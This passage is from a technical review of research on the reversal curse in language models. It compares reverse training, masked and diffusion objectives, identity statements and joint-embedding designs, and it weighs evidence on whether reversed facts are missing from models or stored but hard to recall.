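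If the separation between layers matters, as the layer account holds, a network that passes its input through the same layer several times should do better in reverse than a network with separate layers trained on the same forward facts. None of these comparisons tests this prediction. The weight-asymmetry theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement, because its one-layer model already uses the same embeddings for reading and predicting and still fails in reverse.

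## Which changes to training make the reverse order work, and what do models then store?

Training on both orders of a fact largely removes the reversal curse, but texts often state a fact in only one order. Researchers have therefore changed the training data, the objective, the type of model and its architecture so that models can answer in reverse. Most of these methods make the model predict A at some point in training with B but not A in its context. A few attempt the harder task of getting the model to derive the reverse from the forward fact.

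Suppose a model is trained on a text that says only "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and it can then name the film's director. If training hid her name and made the model fill it in from the title, training taught the model the reverse order directly. If training never did this, the model derived the answer from the forward fact, perhaps with help from other facts it had learned in both orders.

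### Reversed copies of the text

Rewriting every fact in a large corpus by hand is impractical, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reverse the text automatically. They train on each text twice, once as written and once back to front, with ordinary next-token prediction both times. For example, the reversed copy of a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with his mother's name, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and ends in "born was Cruise". This isn't English, but a model can learn it much as it would learn a second language. Training on the reversed copy makes the model predict "Cruise" after his mother's name, which training on the original sentence never does.

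Reversing a text word by word also turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Golovneva and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives. One uses a program to detect names and keep them whole. The other cuts the text into segments of random length, up to a set maximum, and reverses the order of the segments but not the words inside them. They compared these methods on artificial facts linking pairs of invented names. The training data included every fact in forward order and half of them in reverse as well, and they tested the models on the missing reversals.

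| Reversed copies | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Random segments of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 95.8 percent is surprising because *The Factorization Curse* found that token-reversed copies did not help with two-token names. One possible reason is that half of the facts here also appeared in both orders in normal text, which could have taught the model to put a reversed name back in its normal order. If so, this skill did not extend to longer names.

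Tests on Allen-Zhu and Li's biography dataset show that the new knowledge is narrow. A model trained on reversed copies that kept names whole could give a person's full name from all six attributes 99 percent of the time, up from zero. When asked for the surname alone, it was right 0.3 percent of the time, evidently because it could reach the surname only by writing the first name before it. With word-by-word reversal, accuracy was 99.3 percent for surnames and zero for full names. No method worked when the question gave only a birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, and the researchers think the model ties it to those details jointly.

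After fine-tuning on invented people, with names before descriptions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could name 90 percent of them from their descriptions if the reversed copies kept names whole, and 99 percent if they used random segments. In the other direction, producing a description from a name, accuracy was 70 percent with random segments but only 6 percent with names kept whole, presumably because the words of the description were still in reverse order.

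Pretraining is a harder test. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and tested whether it could name celebrities from their parents. It was right 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for a model trained with the same computation on two trillion tokens in the normal order. But it named parents from celebrities, normally the easier task, only 0.8 percent of the time, so the model was too weak for these results to show much. The method did little harm on other tasks. The version that reversed random segments averaged 48.8 on standard benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for a model trained once on the same text and 49.4 for the model trained on twice as much.

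### Filling in hidden words

Changing the training objective can make the reverse order work without garbled text. When Lv and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter GLM model to fill in blanks, its reverse accuracy rose from 0 to 88 percent. The 10-billion-parameter version's reverse accuracy rose from 0 to 74 percent, but its forward accuracy fell from 72 to 63 percent.

Most large models cannot train this way, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Lv and colleagues' method, BICO, lets tokens attend to later ones as well during fine-tuning. It hides 15 percent of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. A model like Llama has never attended to later tokens before, so BICO treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. About half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction, and after fine-tuning the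 model generates text in the usual way. On the name-first facts, reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and to 72 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

When descriptions came before names in training, BICO made the right description more likely after the name but hardly increased the number of exact matches. Gains on more practical tasks were small. On arithmetic problems rewritten to give the answer and ask for a missing quantity, accuracy rose from 5.3 to 6.5 percent. In a translation test, a Llama model was trained on 100 Chinese phrases, each followed by its English translation. It translated 69 percent of them back into Chinese after training with BICO, 63 percent after ordinary training and 51 percent before training. The six-phrase difference between BICO and ordinary training is weak evidence, and the 12-point gain from ordinary training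 may only reflect practice with the format.

Masked fine-tuning, which Xu Pan and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the attention and the next-token objective unchanged. As Coda-Forno and colleagues describe it, the model receives a text with some words hidden, followed by the complete text, which it learns to predict token by token. If the first version reads "[hidden] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model can use the title to predict "Daphne" at the start of the complete text. At test time it gets an ordinary question. Next-token prediction therefore does not by itself prevent a model from learning the reverse order, provided that the training text requires it to predict A from B.

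Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masked fine-tuning with masked training on four datasets. In each, many facts appeared in both orders, and the test asked for the reverse of other facts. Models given ordinary next-token training still scored close to zero. The table covers the three datasets on which they also tried training that never hid A.

| Dataset | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | When training never hid A |
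|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, models trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't show which method is better, because in the second and third rows masked training used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while masked fine-tuning used Gemma 3, an autoregressive model with 4 billion.

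The last column is more informative. Coda-Forno and colleagues summarise it as a need for A to be a prediction target, but this is slightly too loose for masked fine-tuning. The complete second copy always contains A, so the model has to predict A whether or not the first copy hid it. If the first copy shows A, however, the model can copy it from there. Training must include predicting A from B when A isn't already in the context. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies failed for much the same reason when they repeated the name in every sentence.

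The same rule applies to the forward direction. When the researchers hid A and the relation during training but always left B visible, a masked model produced B 0 percent of the time when asked to complete a sentence it had trained on.

### Models that generate in any order

The basic training of masked diffusion models includes predicting earlier words from later ones. Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2025, to restore text after masking a random share of its tokens, from none to all. When the text contains "A is B", training sometimes hides A and leaves B visible, so the model is also trained to predict A from B. LLaDA generates text in a similar way, by filling in masked tokens over several steps.

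The supply is incomplete, though, because the gap comes first in "[hidden] is B" and last in "B is [hidden]". Jeon and colleagues prove that a small training step on the first sentence also helps with the second, at least through the stored link from B to A that both positions share. Let $\nabla_B$ be the gradient with respect to the stored links that start from B, let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the attention from the gap to B in the two sentences, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's predictions for the gap. Then

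$$\nabla_B\mathcal{L}_1\cdot\nabla_B\mathcal{L}_2=\alpha_1\alpha_2\Big[(1-p_1(A))(1-p_2(A))+\sum_{C\neq A}p_1(C)\,p_2(C)\Big].$$

Every term on the right is positive, so lowering the first loss lowers the second. In the table model of next-token training, the corresponding product was zero.

The theorem covers only one group of parameters in a one-layer model and a single small step, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In practice, one-layer models with the common RoPE position encoding reached 34 to 56 percent in reverse, depending on the length of the text. Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA on forward statements about parents and children. The probability of the right reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the right forward answer.

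In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA can still do badly on reverse questions. They trained it further on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions and answers in the same direction. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7 percent and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.9 percent, although the answer to both is A. The wording explains some of the errors, because LLaDA scored only 24.5 percent on "Whose child is A?", where the answer is the parent, as in training. On facts about companies and their chief executives, it scored 78 percent on a reworded forward question and below 0.4 percent on both reverse questions.

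The training procedure may explain part of this. He and colleagues first trained the model for three passes through the data with random masking. In the second stage, they trained it for 50 passes and always hid only the answer. Most of the training on these facts therefore ran in one direction, from question to answer.

He and colleagues give three causes of the reversal curse: the model splits names across several steps, the training data lack reversed facts, and they lack statements that connect a relation to its inverse. Splitting names accounts for 27 percent of the mistakes, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. To address these causes, they hide each name as a whole and add 200 facts in reverse order and 200 sentences of the form "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's child", in which the model must restore the last word.

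Accuracy rose only slightly, to 49.8 percent on "Who is B's child?" and 26.3 percent on "Whose parent is B?", and stayed below 3 percent on the company questions. If the test covered all 1,513 facts, memorising the 200 extra reversals would have raised the score on "Who is B's child?" by about 7 points. It rose by only 3, so the model may not have learned even those.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* suggests why wording matters so much. The researchers hid parts of a statement from LLaDA until it lost the answer, then restored pieces of its internal state to see which ones brought it back. Restoring attention in the first layer and the feed-forward parts of the next eight layers together recovered 94 percent of what was lost. The first layer mixes the relation's wording into the position of whichever name is visible, and the later layers use this mixture to look up the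 fact. "Who is B's child?" and "Whose parent is B?" therefore start the lookup with different mixtures, and training on one form may not carry over to the other.

### One record or two?

A model that answers in both directions could store the fact as a single record or as a separate one-way link for each direction. The theory of masked diffusion models suggests separate links. In the one-layer model of Jeon and colleagues, the same link leads from B to A in both positions, but the link from A to B is a different entry in the matrix. Such a model can use each link wherever the gap is, but it still needs both links to answer in both directions.

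Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activity in trained models' feed-forward layers just before the models answered questions about 20 facts, and measured the angle between the patterns for different questions. The pattern for a reverse question remained far from the pattern for the matching forward question.

Two patterns can be far apart and still be connected in a regular way, as when the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. After masked training, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same A. They conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries.

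This evidence is limited because it comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and because a linear classifier cannot detect a connection that is regular but nonlinear. The paper also contradicts itself on how the models organise facts. Its distance results suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by A more strongly than masked training does, but its discussion of the classifier states the opposite.

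There is also a more basic problem. Forward and reverse questions have different cues and different answers, so the activity just before the answer should differ even if both questions draw on one record. Kim and colleagues' shared relation matrix illustrates this. Represent A as $(1,0)$ and B as $(0,1)$, and store the fact as a single 1 in the matrix:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\top}M=(0,1)=B^{\top},\qquad MB=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=A.$$

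Both questions have the same number as their answer, but the two results are at right angles to each other. A large distance between them cannot show that the model has stored the fact twice.

A better test is to change one direction and check the other. *Factual Access States* edited false facts into LLaDA and Dream, a similar model with 7 billion parameters. Editing only the forward direction succeeded about 95 percent of the time, but accuracy on reverse questions stayed at 22 percent for LLaDA and 20 percent for Dream. Writing a second entry for the reverse direction raised reverse accuracy to 42 percent for LLaDA and 73 percent for Dream. Fitting both entries to several partly hidden versions of the sentence raised it to 63 and 84 percent.

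As with ROME, the one-way result is partly a product of the method. The separation was also incomplete, because the forward edit raised scores by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream on another reverse test, in which the model judges an answer rather than supplying one. Still, these models are much larger than those in the classifier study, and the edits show that changing one direction can leave direct recall in the other unchanged. Separate links are the better explanation for masked models, though the evidence doesn't rule out some sharing.

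Separate links can still respect the relation between two things. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", Coda-Forno and colleagues' models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They gave "femp" only when the relation was also reversed, as in "glon are less dangerous than". The training data never contained the reversed sentence for the tested facts, so the models must have learned from other facts how "more dangerous than" relates to "less dangerous than". Training taught the models to predict "femp" from "glon", but they had to infer which relations that prediction fits.

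### Adding statements that say nothing new

Ma and colleagues claim to avoid supplying reversed facts. Their Identity Bridge supplements forward facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" with statements that only link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob".

Ma and colleagues' theorem concerns a one-layer transformer that always attends equally to the person and the relation. Each person has a separate, unrelated embedding. The embedding of "wife" is the negative of that of "husband", and the embedding of the identity relation is zero. They also assume that the optimisation problem describing the end of training has a single solution. Under these conditions, a model trained on forward facts and identity statements scores the right reverse answer above every alternative.

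The proof relies on the tendency of such training towards a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and is lower when a few patterns account for all its entries. A simplified example with one couple shows why identity statements matter. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob, and let $x$ be the missing link from Bob to Alice:

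$$\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix holds only the forward fact. Its nuclear norm is $1+|x|$, which is smallest when $x=0$, so no reverse link forms. The second also holds the identity statements. Its nuclear norm is about 2.24 when $x=0$ but falls to 2 when $x=1$, because all four entries are then equal. The reverse link makes the matrix simpler, so training favours it. The equal entries also link Bob to Bob as strongly as to Alice, so the model has to rely on the relation to choose between them.

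Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples. When the training data included identity statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse, and about 60 percent of the time it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Reverse accuracy rose to about 50 percent when they replaced those statements with ones like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. A test with parents and children gave a similar result.

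Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of names and the weight decay. It was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers, but 10 percent for three-token names. It was 55 percent at the best weight decay setting and 12 percent at half that setting.

The model has to infer this answer, because no training example shows Bob's name while hiding Alice's. Alice's name is a prediction target, but it is already in the question, and Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that copying a visible name teaches a model nothing about the reverse. To answer correctly, the model has to connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob" and apply what it learned about the first to the second. Its 50 percent accuracy is far too high for guessing among 100 candidates.

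But the working version gives the model more help than the name "Identity Bridge" suggests, because each tested couple has its own extra sentence that already pairs the reverse relation with the right answer. Anyone who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" can as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice". The result therefore matters less as a way to train better models than as evidence that a pretrained next-token model can answer in the reverse order without training on the reversed facts themselves.

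### Giving a concept the same representation in both roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that most remedies only work around the failure because they leave the two directions unconnected. Their first experiment used no names. Each person and each relation was a single unit with its own embedding, and a standard transformer learned to predict the second person in a fact from the first person and the relation. The training data included both directions for one group of people and only one direction for another, and they tested the model on the missing direction.

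The models mostly got it right, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 when the correct answer ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks second, and so on. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best reached on the test at any point in training. Even so, the models had no practice with the missing direction of these facts, so they must have learned a general rule from the first group and applied it to the second.

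When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name instead, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent, whatever the depth of the network. They attribute this to the binding problem from cognitive science, the question of how a brain or network joins scattered information into one concept. A transformer represents a name it reads in its lower layers and a name it outputs in its upper layers. If it doesn't connect the two, it can't use what it learned when Bob was the answer once it reads about Bob.

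They call the second difficulty entanglement. A network computes its representation of a person from the tokens of the name, so people with similar names activate some of the same units. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the patterns of activity from which a layer computes them. A training step of size $\eta$ then changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}.$$

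The second term is interference. If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is 0.3, then $a$ also moves by 30 percent of the step meant for $b$.

To fix the first difficulty, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Their version predicts a representation of the next name instead of its tokens. One part of the network turns each name into a representation, and another part predicts the representation of the answer. Training makes this prediction match the right person's representation better than those of the other people in the same batch. The network therefore uses the same representation for Bob when it reads "Bob" and when Bob is the answer it must predict.

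A simple case shows how this could make a fact reversible. Suppose training makes every husband's representation equal to his wife's plus a fixed offset $d$, so that Bob = Alice + $d$. Bob's representation then contains information about Alice. If the network has learned from other couples that "wife" means subtracting $d$, it can recover Alice from Bob without having been trained on this couple in the reverse order.

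The design generalized to the missing direction, but it did worse as the network got deeper and as more people shared the same first or last name. With 20 people per name, some of the deeper models scored almost zero. Wang and Sun then added a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each name, so the units for different names hardly overlap. This improved the design's results considerably but did nothing for an ordinary transformer, which suggests that separating the concepts helps only once each has a consistent representation.

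The repaired model can also use reversal within longer chains of reasoning. Given "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", it has to work out 8 and then attach that value to Z, which takes a reversal. On problems with up to about 6,500 such facts, it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2025. The comparison favours the repaired model, because it had trained on the facts while the other two had to find them in a very long prompt.

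This is better evidence of derivation than the Identity Bridge offers, since the tested facts have no extra sentences of their own. But the researchers had to tell the network where each concept begins and ends. They also acknowledge that the memory layer relies on every concept having exactly one name and would hinder learning when several names refer to the same thing. Their model picks the closest match from the known concepts, whereas a language model must write a name token by token.

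The architecture may not need to change, either. Kim and colleagues got ordinary next-token models to derive missing parents, in some runs almost perfectly, by increasing weight decay. Wang and Sun mention varying the network's depth and whether its input and output share embeddings, but neither change tests the effect of weight decay. The family data were easier in other ways, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the complete failure on two-token names may partly reflect how those models were trained.

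A network can therefore learn to derive the reverse of a fact, and neither next-token prediction nor the transformer design prevents this. So far, only small models trained on artificial facts have done it, usually with many examples of the inverse relation. Reverse training and masked diffusion, the remedies that come closest to working on ordinary text, train the model directly on the reverse prediction. Their success shows that models can store both directions, but it is not evidence that a model trained on one direction also learns the other.

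## Is the reversed fact missing from the model, or stored but hard to recall?

When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on facts that put the name first, it almost never produced the name when given the description. When they put the same kind of fact in the prompt instead, even the small GPT-3 models reversed it with 96.67 to 100 percent accuracy. The failure must therefore come from what training left in the weights.

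Training may never have formed a link from the description to the name, or it may have formed one that the question is too weak a cue to activate, much as a person may fail to recall a name but recognize it immediately in a list. If the link exists, a better cue should bring out the name. Otherwise, a cue can help only by giving the model another route to the answer, so interpreting much of the evidence depends on knowing whether such a route was available.

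### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Besides their nonsense comparisons, Lampinen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, supplying the facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. For each description, they computed the probability of four names, one right and three wrong, without listing them in the prompt, and took the most probable as the model's answer. The model was nearly always right when the facts were in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

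The model scored below chance because it favored names it had learned to produce after descriptions in training, whatever description it was given. These were the names of other celebrities, whom the training data covered in both orders. This strong bias could hide a weak link to the right name, but the earlier comparison of correct and random names in GPT-3 showed no sign of such a link.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. After training on these, the model scored above chance on reversals. The researchers suspect that it relied on indirect associations. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may connect eagles with birds through the wings, without reversing anything. Some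 success on a reversal test therefore doesn't show that a reverse link exists.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a more general weakness. The title comes from experiments with rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right places when they were hungry or thirsty later. They had learned something they had no use for at the time. According to the paper, language models mostly fail to learn this way. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" prepares a model for "Who did Plato teach?" but not for "Who taught Aristotle?", even though the model has learned both the fact and how to reverse one.

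To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities, with 20 relations and the inverse of each. The training data held 20,000 facts in forward order and 19,800 of their reversals, and they tested the models on the other 200. An eighth of the training sequences showed facts in both directions side by side. The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Lack of practice can't be the reason, since the training data included the reversals of 99 percent of the facts. Wang and Sun's models, which represented each person as a single unit, mostly derived the missing direction, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

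The failure disappeared when the researchers retrieved the relevant training document and put it in the prompt. They chose the document themselves, so the experiment didn't test how well a system could find it. This matters little for reversals, because a keyword search for "Aristotle" finds "Plato taught Aristotle" regardless of the order of the names. Even with retrieval, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12 percent without the side-by-side examples.

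In another of their tests, which involved no reversal, models learned codebooks that map each input symbol to an output symbol. The models could recite a codebook and use it to encode messages, but they failed to encode with entries they had only ever recited. If both failures have the same cause, word order is just one way a question can differ from the task in which the model learned the fact.

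### How well recent models recall and recognise facts

These are controlled experiments on small models or invented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) examines what 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, retained from ordinary training. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. The article mentions the band before the bassist, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band.

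A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply the later of the two names when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text, two in each direction. In each case the model made eight attempts, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without thinking (writing out intermediate text before answering). The direction of the question accounted for part of this failure. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled the answer to 82.9 percent of the direct questions and 74 percent of the reverse ones. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about as hard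 for the other four.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it. Their title refers to missing facts as "empty shelves" and to facts that are stored but hard to recall as "lost keys".

GPT-5's 74 percent is far above the near-zero scores of the fine-tuning experiments, but it is weak evidence that the model can reverse a fact, because its training text may well have stated many of these facts in both orders. As with GPT-4, outsiders can't check whether it did.

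Some of the reverse questions also contain extra clues. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several answers, so the question must include another detail, such as the name of the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model can then identify the film, *There's Still Tomorrow*, from its director without using the festival. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and the gap may have changed in later models.

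The definition of "encoded" is a bigger problem. Both tests of encoding give the model text that starts with the first name and ask for the second. Calderon and colleagues wrote no reverse version because the text before the answer would often contain the answer. A fact therefore counts as encoded if the model has the forward link. A model with only one-way links would pass the encoding test and fail the reverse question, and this would be counted as failed recall. The researchers found the same gap between directions when they included facts that were not encoded. That resolves a concern about how they selected the facts, but not the problem with the definition. Their case for two-way storage therefore depends on the multiple-choice results.

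### Checking each candidate forwards

A multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. If a model is asked which band Bobby Paterson formed and is offered Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, it can start from each band and check who was in it. This requires only the link from band to bassist, which the model can learn from the Wikipedia article. The model could therefore recognize the answer reliably even if the reverse link, from bassist to band, were missing.

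Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, give evidence that models work this way. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities, some with the name first and some with the description first. They then asked the models for names and for descriptions, using open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the range across the six models. For open questions, the score measures how many words of the right answer appear in the response.

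| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Give the description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Give the name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Give the description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Give the name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The second row resembles the result for GPT-5. The models can't produce the name, but they choose it from four options about 70 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models don't understand that A and B are the same person.

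The last row is harder to reconcile with that reading. In that row, the models could produce the right name unaided nearly every time, yet they did no better than chance at picking it from four options. If training had created a two-way association, the order of the training text should not have affected recognition. A memory only that the name and description occurred together can't explain the pattern either, since they occurred together in both groups.

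Checking each name in the options against the question explains both rows. Models trained on facts that put the name first could recall the description for each name and compare it with the question. Models trained on facts that put the description first had no link from name to description, and they evidently didn't work out the name from the question and look for it among the options instead. When the researchers told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70 percent of cases, and usually in more than 90 percent. One model that had learned who composed "Abyssal Melodies" wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose Pendleton.

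The experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash also fits this account. It used the same invented celebrities and a choice of four names, but the names were not in the prompt, so the model had nothing to check. Gemini scored near zero, while the chat models scored about 70 percent. Differences in the models and the wrong options may also have contributed to this gap.

*Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026) uses forward checking to train small models, called students, to name a child from a parent, with larger models as teachers. Since the teachers rarely produce the right child when asked, they score a list of candidates instead. For a parent $q$ and a candidate child $c$, the score is the average log-probability per token that the teacher assigns to the parent's name after the words "$c$'s parent is". The highest-scoring candidate becomes the student's training answer.

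This can be compared directly with scoring in reverse, which measures how probable each child's name is after "$q$'s child is". The probability of the parent's name is the same for every candidate. So by Bayes' rule, if a model's probabilities were consistent, subtracting the log-probability of each child's name by itself from the reverse score would give the same ranking as the forward score. In practice the rankings differ. For the actress Susana Dosamantes, Diego Luna had the highest plain reverse score and Odiseo Bichir had the highest corrected one, while her daughter, Paulina Rubio, had the highest forward score. The table shows how often the top candidate was right for 512 parents.

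| Candidates | Forward score | Corrected reverse score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 names, chosen at random | 87.9% | 73.4% |
| 64 names, chosen to look similar | 71.3% | 55.9% |
| The full list of names | 66.2% | 39.1% |

The left-hand column shows how much a model can recognise through forward links alone. The right-hand column better tests whether a reverse link exists, because reverse scoring never places the child's name before the parent's. A random guess among 64 names would be right less than 2 percent of the time, so the teachers' weights contain a good deal of information that leads from parent to child, even though the teachers rarely output the child's name.

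This is probably the best evidence that the reverse of a fact can be stored but hard to recall. It has two weaknesses. Parents and children often share a surname, and the drop in accuracy on similar-looking names suggests that shared surnames contribute to the scores. The people are also real, so some training texts will have named the parent first. Still, it shows how recall can fail even when the link is present. A weak link may be enough to rank the right name above 63 others but not above everything else the model could write.

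Which direction works better depends on which person is better known. The children in the main dataset all have English Wikipedia articles, and for them the sentence that begins with the child gave better results. Seo and Lim then collected 1,024 facts in which only the parent has an article, and the sentence that begins with the parent did better. This held whichever of the two people the question asked for. A likely reason is that writers make the better-known person the subject of the sentence. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a similar bias in recognition. Models readily identified a fact as true when its subject was mentioned often and its object rarely, but struggled when the same fact was stated in reverse. The bias appeared in OLMo, whose training data are public, and again in Llama and Qwen models. Recognition can therefore depend on direction too, and the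 equal scores that Calderon and colleagues found in multiple choice may depend on the format.

The students needed explicit training in the reverse order before they could name a child from its parent. Those that never trained on parent-to-child answers named the child less than 3 percent of the time, even when they trained by filling in masked tokens or on statements like those of the Identity Bridge. Other students trained on answers chosen by forward scoring, which drew on the teachers' forward links. In the test with random lists, these students named the right child for about 85 percent of the parents. The parents were the same as in training, so the students were repeating answers they had learned.

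### Does thinking work the same way?

Models do better on reverse questions when they think before answering. With thinking switched on, GPT-5's recall of encoded facts rose by 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones, and the gap between the directions shrank from 9 points to 2. Across the models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with at most about 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded.

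Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. They consider it less likely that the model infers the answer from other knowledge, because the facts are simple and need no chain of reasoning, and because thinking helps much more with stored facts than with others.

Neither argument rules out forward checking. A model that needs the name of Paterson's band could list Scottish bands of the 1980s and go through their members until it reaches him. This short inference depends on the fact being encoded, which means that the model has the link from band to bassist. Forward checking would therefore produce the same pattern as better recall of a reverse link.

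Thinking was about equally effective on direct and reverse questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 missed 17.1 percent of the direct questions and 26 percent of the reverse ones. With thinking, it recovered 12 points on direct questions, or about 70 percent of its failures, and 19 points on reverse questions, or about 73 percent. The gain was larger on reverse questions because there were more failures to recover, so it doesn't by itself favour forward checking, which would not help on direct questions. A general aid to recall would be expected to produce similar recovery rates in both directions, though a mixture of mechanisms could also produce them.

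*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined how thinking helps models answer simple factual questions, but did not separate direct questions from reverse ones. It found that the text a model writes before answering seldom contains step-by-step deductions, and tends instead to list possible answers, recall related facts or describe a plan for a search. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name if it answered at once, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the right one. This resembles how GPT-4 finds the previous verse in the Bible, because both models answer a hard question by reciting what they learned in the order they learned it.

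Related facts helped on their own. The researchers extracted them from the model's thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking switched off. The model then did much better than with meaningless text of the same length. For the Nepal question, supplying the other kings was enough for the model to recall the tenth.

But meaningless text also helped. Without thinking, the model answered 20.6 percent of one set of questions correctly and 45.7 percent of another. When the researchers replaced its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it scored 26.2 and 55.4 percent, compared with 27.9 and 56.9 percent with its own thinking. Filler therefore gave most of the benefit when the model had one attempt, although real thinking had a larger advantage when it could try many times. Filler names no candidates, so a written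 list of them can't be the whole explanation, but the model might still compare candidates internally while it processes the filler.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that false facts in a model's thinking can lead to wrong answers. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions explain some of this gap, but a smaller one remained when they compared attempts at the same question. The chat model that chose Xavier Pendleton also did so after stating something false in its thinking.

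Current models could probably recall more by reasoning than they do now. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best retrieves what they have stored, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. A smaller gap between direct and reverse questions in future models might therefore come from better recall, with no change in how training stores facts.

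### When a stored fact gives a score of zero

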